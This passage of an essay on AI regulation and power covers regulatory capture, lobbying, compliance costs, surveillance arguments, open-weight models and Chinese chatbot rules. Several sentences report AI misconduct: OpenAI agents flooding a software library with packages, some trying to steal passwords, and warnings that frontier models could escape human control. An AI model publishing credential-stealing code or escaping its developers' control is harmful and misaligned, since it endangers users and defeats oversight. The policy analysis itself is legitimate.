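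His strongest points come from Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission on regulation. Large companies can move across borders, while small regulators each enforce a few rules in one country. Governments also buy from these companies, so they may not want the public to know how the systems work, and trade secrecy helps them avoid explaining. Both points apply to the agency with one supplier. An agency cannot easily punish a company it depends on, and the same government may employ the regulator.

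Regulators also depend on companies for information. LawAI reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords, and that the company did not tell the AI Office. OpenAI may have believed that the law did not require a report. If companies report only the problems they think are serious enough, a regulator may never learn of the others, just as Smuha's citizen never discovers that a system has treated her unfairly.

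Pournaras and colleagues are less pessimistic in the introduction to their handbook on AI and democracy. They agree that parliaments are struggling to keep up with technology, but they think people can design AI systems that support democratic principles. The Omnibus gives some support to both views. Legislators changed a major law in about eight months, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the Omnibus's entry into force in July 2026, but much of what they did was postpone the rules.

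### The resolution of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution on AI and the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). Members said that AI must not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. The resolution is not binding (Haberler, *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti*, 2026).

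EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) lists the main requests from members of the European Parliament, which cover several matters that the AI Act leaves out. MEPs want EU institutions to prioritize European AI tools, and they want the EU to have "strategic autonomy" at every stage of AI production so that it depends less on foreign suppliers. An agency that relied on a single European company would be just as dependent on its supplier, but European law would be easier to enforce against that company. MEPs also want an international agreement on the most dangerous technologies, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

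Members also want to add rights to the Charter, including algorithmic transparency and protection of a person's identity and likeness, and to reform European electoral law. Both changes would need the agreement of every member state. Governments have left an earlier electoral reform, which Parliament adopted in 2022, without a decision for years.

Parliament can create one of the proposed bodies, an "AI observatory", by itself. It would help Parliament's committees to evaluate AI laws and study how AI affects elections and the balance of power between the EU's institutions. That balance could shift if the Commission, which drafts the laws, had much better AI than the members of Parliament who have to check them. The observatory is supposed to be budget-neutral, so its staff would presumably come from other parts of Parliament's administration.

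## Can AI regulation itself concentrate power?

The AI observatory that members of the European Parliament want would mostly give advice. Most AI rules go further, letting officials fine a company, read its records or stop it from selling a model. Critics object that such powers can worsen the concentration of power that regulation is meant to prevent. Rules may shield the largest companies from competition, enforcement may require extensive surveillance, and a government may silence its opponents in the name of protecting society.

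### Compliance costs and licences

Some of the costs of obeying a law barely depend on a company's size. A safety law may require every developer it covers to write a safety framework, test its models and report incidents, whether the developer has a million customers or a hundred. In this invented example, the work costs $4 million a year:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $20 million |
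| Compliance cost | $4 million | $4 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.02 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Cost if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million | $4 million | Nothing |

Real figures for the cost of AI regulation are hard to find. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* criticizes opponents of regulation for not estimating its costs, and calls those costs trivial for trillion-dollar companies. That is a reasonable answer to people who fear that regulation will make America lose to China, but the same costs may be far from trivial for a small company.

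Privacy law offers better evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the GDPR took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. But they tended to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. These changes had mostly disappeared by the end of the year, except among advertising suppliers.

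A licence can be a bigger obstacle than a fixed cost. A new company that spends $3 million a month and has to wait six months for approval needs $18 million before it can sell anything. When Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models, the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity called the idea a "regulatory moat". The group's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* also objects to exempting small firms, because a start-up would then have a reason to stay small.

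Legislators have nonetheless relied on exemptions for smaller developers. California's SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to PYMNTS, IBM and Meta complained that New York's bill would burden small developers. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train their models.

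Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that such thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", with companies arranging their business to stay just below them. In the example above, a company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would suddenly owe $4 million, or 0.8 per cent of its revenue. Few companies would turn away customers to save that much, but they might do so to avoid a long wait for a licence.

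The choice of threshold matters more to a challenger trying to catch up, because it has to train a large model before it has many customers. A revenue threshold exempts such a company. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act depends only on computing power, so it would stop a challenger with little revenue as well as a rich market leader.

### Regulatory capture

Exemptions do less to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to regulate. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on companies for information or hope to work for them later. A company with billions at stake will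 also attend every hearing, and most voters will be absent.

Some critics on the left saw this danger in the response to the AI scares of September 2026. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) accused Democrats of panicking when they could use existing laws. They also objected to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. They read it as a proposal to let the biggest companies coordinate, and they called plans for a self-regulatory standards body "cartelization". They suspected that the real reason for a slowdown might be the companies' heavy spending rather than safety.

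Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that four paying chatbot users then filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of breaking competition law by coordinating. Exempting small firms from safety rules would not address this complaint, because customers of the leading firms would lose if those firms agreed to release fewer or weaker models, even if start-ups faced no restrictions.

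The companies may still have been right that none of them could safely slow down alone. But legislators could set a limit for everyone, which would remove the need for a private agreement and let voters punish whoever set the limit badly. The companies instead got something closer to self-regulation that month. Lau and colleagues describe an accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, promising internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. They also report that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

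The law professor Zephyr Teachout distrusts a new agency as much as a private agreement. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she says AI companies have been asking for immunity from competition law, an end to state enforcement and a federal agency to license large models. She thinks they find new regulators easier to control than old laws. She would rather strengthen the existing law on dangerous products, under which state attorneys general and private citizens can sue, and add safety laws to it. A company that captured one federal agency would then still face many other enforcers.

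Lawsuits have made cars and medicines safer, as Teachout says, and the threat of one can discourage investors before anybody gets hurt. But lawsuits work badly for harms without a complainant, such as the disappearance of protest in the town with the cameras. They are also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

### Which laws do AI companies lobby for?

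The leading AI companies' lobbying is mixed, whereas one would expect them to ask for more safety laws if those laws mainly protected them. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI supported four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments, and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Yet Leading the Future, a political fund supported by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes lawmakers who want tough state rules. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, this fund and others like it want one national framework that overrides state AI laws.

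A rival network, Public First, says it favours tighter regulation, and Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law. Campaign Legal Center (2026), in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political funds tied to the industry, some of which do not disclose their donors.

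Companies also pay lobbyists. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million. These totals show how much the companies care about regulation, but not which rules the spending influenced.

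The industry argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow development. Small companies have the most reason to agree, because each state's paperwork adds another fixed cost. But a single federal regulator would also give the largest companies only one agency to influence. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called one bill for a national framework "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". LawAI called the same bill the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but also objected to how many state laws it would override. Congress could reduce this conflict by setting a national minimum and letting states add to it.

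Money has not always been enough. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI funds' direct spending went to contested general election races, and observers told him the funds had realised how unpopular AI had become. Public anger offers some protection against capture, but the public may lose interest once an agency begins writing technical rules.

Leaving AI unregulated would also let power concentrate. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier, 2025) argues that regulation is needed because trillion-dollar AI companies are concentrating power, and that states have to act because Congress has done so little. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to design regulators carefully. It would justify having no regulator only if a captured one were worse than unregulated companies, as the Civil Aeronautics Board may have been for anyone hoping to start an airline.

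### Surveillance to prevent catastrophe

Even a regulator that nobody has captured could be dangerous if it had to watch everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Governments could hardly ban all three materials, and sooner or later somebody would use such a weapon.

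Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has a limited ability to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would welcome mass destruction. Leaving it would require much stronger policing and global governance. As an extreme illustration, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that lets officials monitor them.

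Arithmetic helps explain why he considers something so drastic. If one person in 100 million would use such a weapon, there would be 80 such people in a world of 8 billion. Even if the police independently had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of them, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 55 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one, the risk would fall to about 8 per cent, but ordinary policing is far less effective than either case assumes.

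Bostrom's case for mass surveillance is conditional, as a reader points out in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). Bostrom does not say that the world is vulnerable in this way or that governments should start handing out tags. He thinks the reason for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he also discusses the dangers of surveillance.

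One critic replies in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing. The first point matters because the risk depends heavily on how many such people there are. If only one person would use the weapon, police with a 99 per cent chance of stopping him would leave a risk of 1 per cent. The second point suggests that governments could restrict a few dangerous lines of research instead of watching everybody. According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

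Surveillance has its own catastrophic risk because, as Kolaja warned, a worse government could inherit the system. If the chance of a ruler turning it against his opponents were 1 per cent each year, the chance over 50 years would be about 40 per cent. People living under it might then be unable to remove him.

The investor Peter Thiel bases his case against AI regulation mainly on this concern. In an interview quoted in Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, he said that the standard political answer to existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its future) is "one-world governance". He fears that someone could take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon. In lectures in 2025, he named Bostrom among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science, according to Reason (2025). When an interviewer quoted Bostrom's paper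 to him, Thiel said that the secular choice between "one world or none" and the religious choice between Antichrist and Armageddon were somehow the same, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post.

Peter Thiel is right that a frightened public may accept powers it cannot later take back. But Fortune (2026) observes that the villain he describes, an administrator who talks of safety and ethics, looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police and intelligence agencies, so his warning applies to some of his own customers. He doesn't distinguish a world police force from a law like SB 53, which mainly requires a few companies to publish documents and report accidents.

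Today's AI rules need much less surveillance than Bostrom's tags because training a frontier model requires large data centres, which are hard to hide. This may not last. If better methods halved the computing needed each year to reach the same abilities, after a decade about ten chips could train a model that needs 10,000 today. A government that still wanted to prevent such training would have to inspect offices and homes. Limits on computing could therefore delay the spread of such models, but a government that tried to enforce them forever might end up with the surveillance that Thiel fears.

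### Open-weight models

Enforcement becomes harder still once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can train the model further in private, which can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see who does this. Supporters of openness value this lack of control because neither a company nor a government can easily take the model away from a newspaper or an opposition party.

Curl and Rozenshtein describe a general conflict in which a rule that decentralises AI can make other rules harder to enforce. For example, a government may have to deal with a model that is good at finding flaws in software. If three companies keep the model on their own computers, officials can ask all three to block attacks on hospitals. But those companies, and anyone who can put pressure on them, also decide which hospitals, journalists and dissidents may use the model for defence. Making the weights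 public removes that power, but it also means that nobody can block the attackers.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release openly, and that developers could spread the benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers supervised access. This would allow independent testing, but the developer would still decide who got access. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues responded to such worries in 2024 by proposing that regulators assess marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what a criminal could already do with a search engine or a closed model. If it adds little, a ban would remove a check on power and make people almost no safer.

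An open model's marginal risk depends on the task and on what other models can already do when it is released. An open model that writes propaganda adds little risk if several closed chatbots already write it well. One that could guide an amateur through making a virus would add a great deal of risk, and its release could not be undone. Since the best open models trail the best closed ones by only months, regulators could use that interval to test the leading models for a few dangerous abilities and give defenders time to prepare, while leaving other models alone. Without a short list of abilities and a deadline for the regulator's decision, a government could use such a rule to delay any model it disliked.

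Open models do not make everyone equally powerful. A city newspaper could probably run one good model for its own staff, but it could not match a ministry that ran a million copies. For most political purposes, a mix of open models and several competing closed ones is probably safer than either alone.

### China's rules on algorithms and chatbots

Rules presented as protecting society can also give a government control over public debate. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or news stories people see, took effect in March 2022. They let users switch off personalised recommendations, forbid unfair price differences between customers, and require delivery apps to consider their drivers' rights. They also require companies to promote "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", phrases that the Communist Party uses for content it approves of.

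China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold core socialist values and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. They do not apply to companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so they restrict what citizens may read more than they restrict model development.

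Both sets of rules impose extra duties on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning those that can shape what people think or help them act together. Companies must assess the security of such a service and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing chatbots, a company prepares at least 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse and checks that it refuses at least 95 per cent of them. The company also prepares at least 500 questions that the chatbot should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The chatbot may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so the company can't comply simply by making it avoid politics.

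The phrase about mobilisation could describe the march in the imagined town. Both European legislators and Chinese officials can say that they are protecting society, although the Europeans worry that AI will discourage people from assembling and the Chinese worry that it will help them assemble.

China has no single comprehensive AI law yet. In March 2024, a group of legal scholars circulated a draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) lists as proposed but not enacted. The draft would give people whose interests are significantly affected by an AI system the right to an explanation and the right to reject decisions made solely by AI. Much of this resembles European law. The draft also lists national security and the public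 interest among its aims, and would let provincial authorities bring in a new operator for computing infrastructure if "significant risks" arose. These provisions would increase the state's power, but the draft would also spread some kinds of power by supporting open-source software and public access to computing power for small companies.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

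The essay may be sincere, since party leaders have as much reason as anyone to fear AI that escapes human control. A government that can stop a company without first persuading a court might act faster in an emergency. But officials could also use new safety powers against a chatbot that was dangerous only to them.

### Protecting a society or protecting its rulers

The wording of a law does not reliably show which of these it will do. The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce risks to "the society as a whole", a phrase hardly more precise than "social stability". Which one a law does depends mostly on what happens when somebody disagrees with the regulator.

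Independent courts are the most obvious safeguard. A company that the European Commission fines under the AI Act can ask the EU's Court of Justice, which is independent of the Commission, to cancel the fine. Chinese citizens and companies can also sue government agencies, and sometimes win, but the Communist Party leads the courts, so a judge is unlikely to reject the Party's view of what social stability requires.

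Open political contest matters because courts can only apply existing law. A rule that restricts criticism of itself is very hard to correct, however good the original reason for it. Europeans who think the AI Act censors chatbots can say so, publish their evidence and vote for a party that would repeal it, whereas in China, chatbot output that criticizes the content rules might break them.

A regulator also needs limits. An agency that may act whenever it sees a threat to society can do more damage than one that may block a model only for specific dangers, must publish its reasons, and loses its emergency powers after a year. These limits matter in democracies too, since Hungary was an EU member when its parliament banned marches in the name of protecting children.

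American legislators are already arguing about how tight the limits should be. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the federal government stop unsafe releases and would override state AI laws. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that this draft would let only the Commerce Department block a model, and only after persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match California's, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

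Safety campaigners said that requiring a judge's approval would make a dangerous model too hard to stop, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the proposal that overrode state laws. But the need to convince a judge would protect a developer from a president who wanted to punish it, a risk Anthropic had reason to recognize after its dispute with the Pentagon. Legislators could protect against both dangerous models and political punishment by letting the department block a model for a few days on its own, then requiring the department to prove its case in court.

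The draft's outside evaluators would be a weaker check. Developers could pay the evaluators, who could certify themselves as qualified. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. California laws signed in September instead create a state framework for certifying independent evaluators and a register of AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues. This should make poor evaluators easier to exclude, though the state will then need protection from capture too.

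Legislators also need advice from people who don't work for the companies. Congress had its own technical advisers until 1995, when a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants to rebuild it. Such an office could tell a committee whether a company was exaggerating the cost of a rule, or whether an agency was exaggerating a danger to get more power. It couldn't license or fine anyone, so a company would gain less by capturing it than by capturing a regulator.
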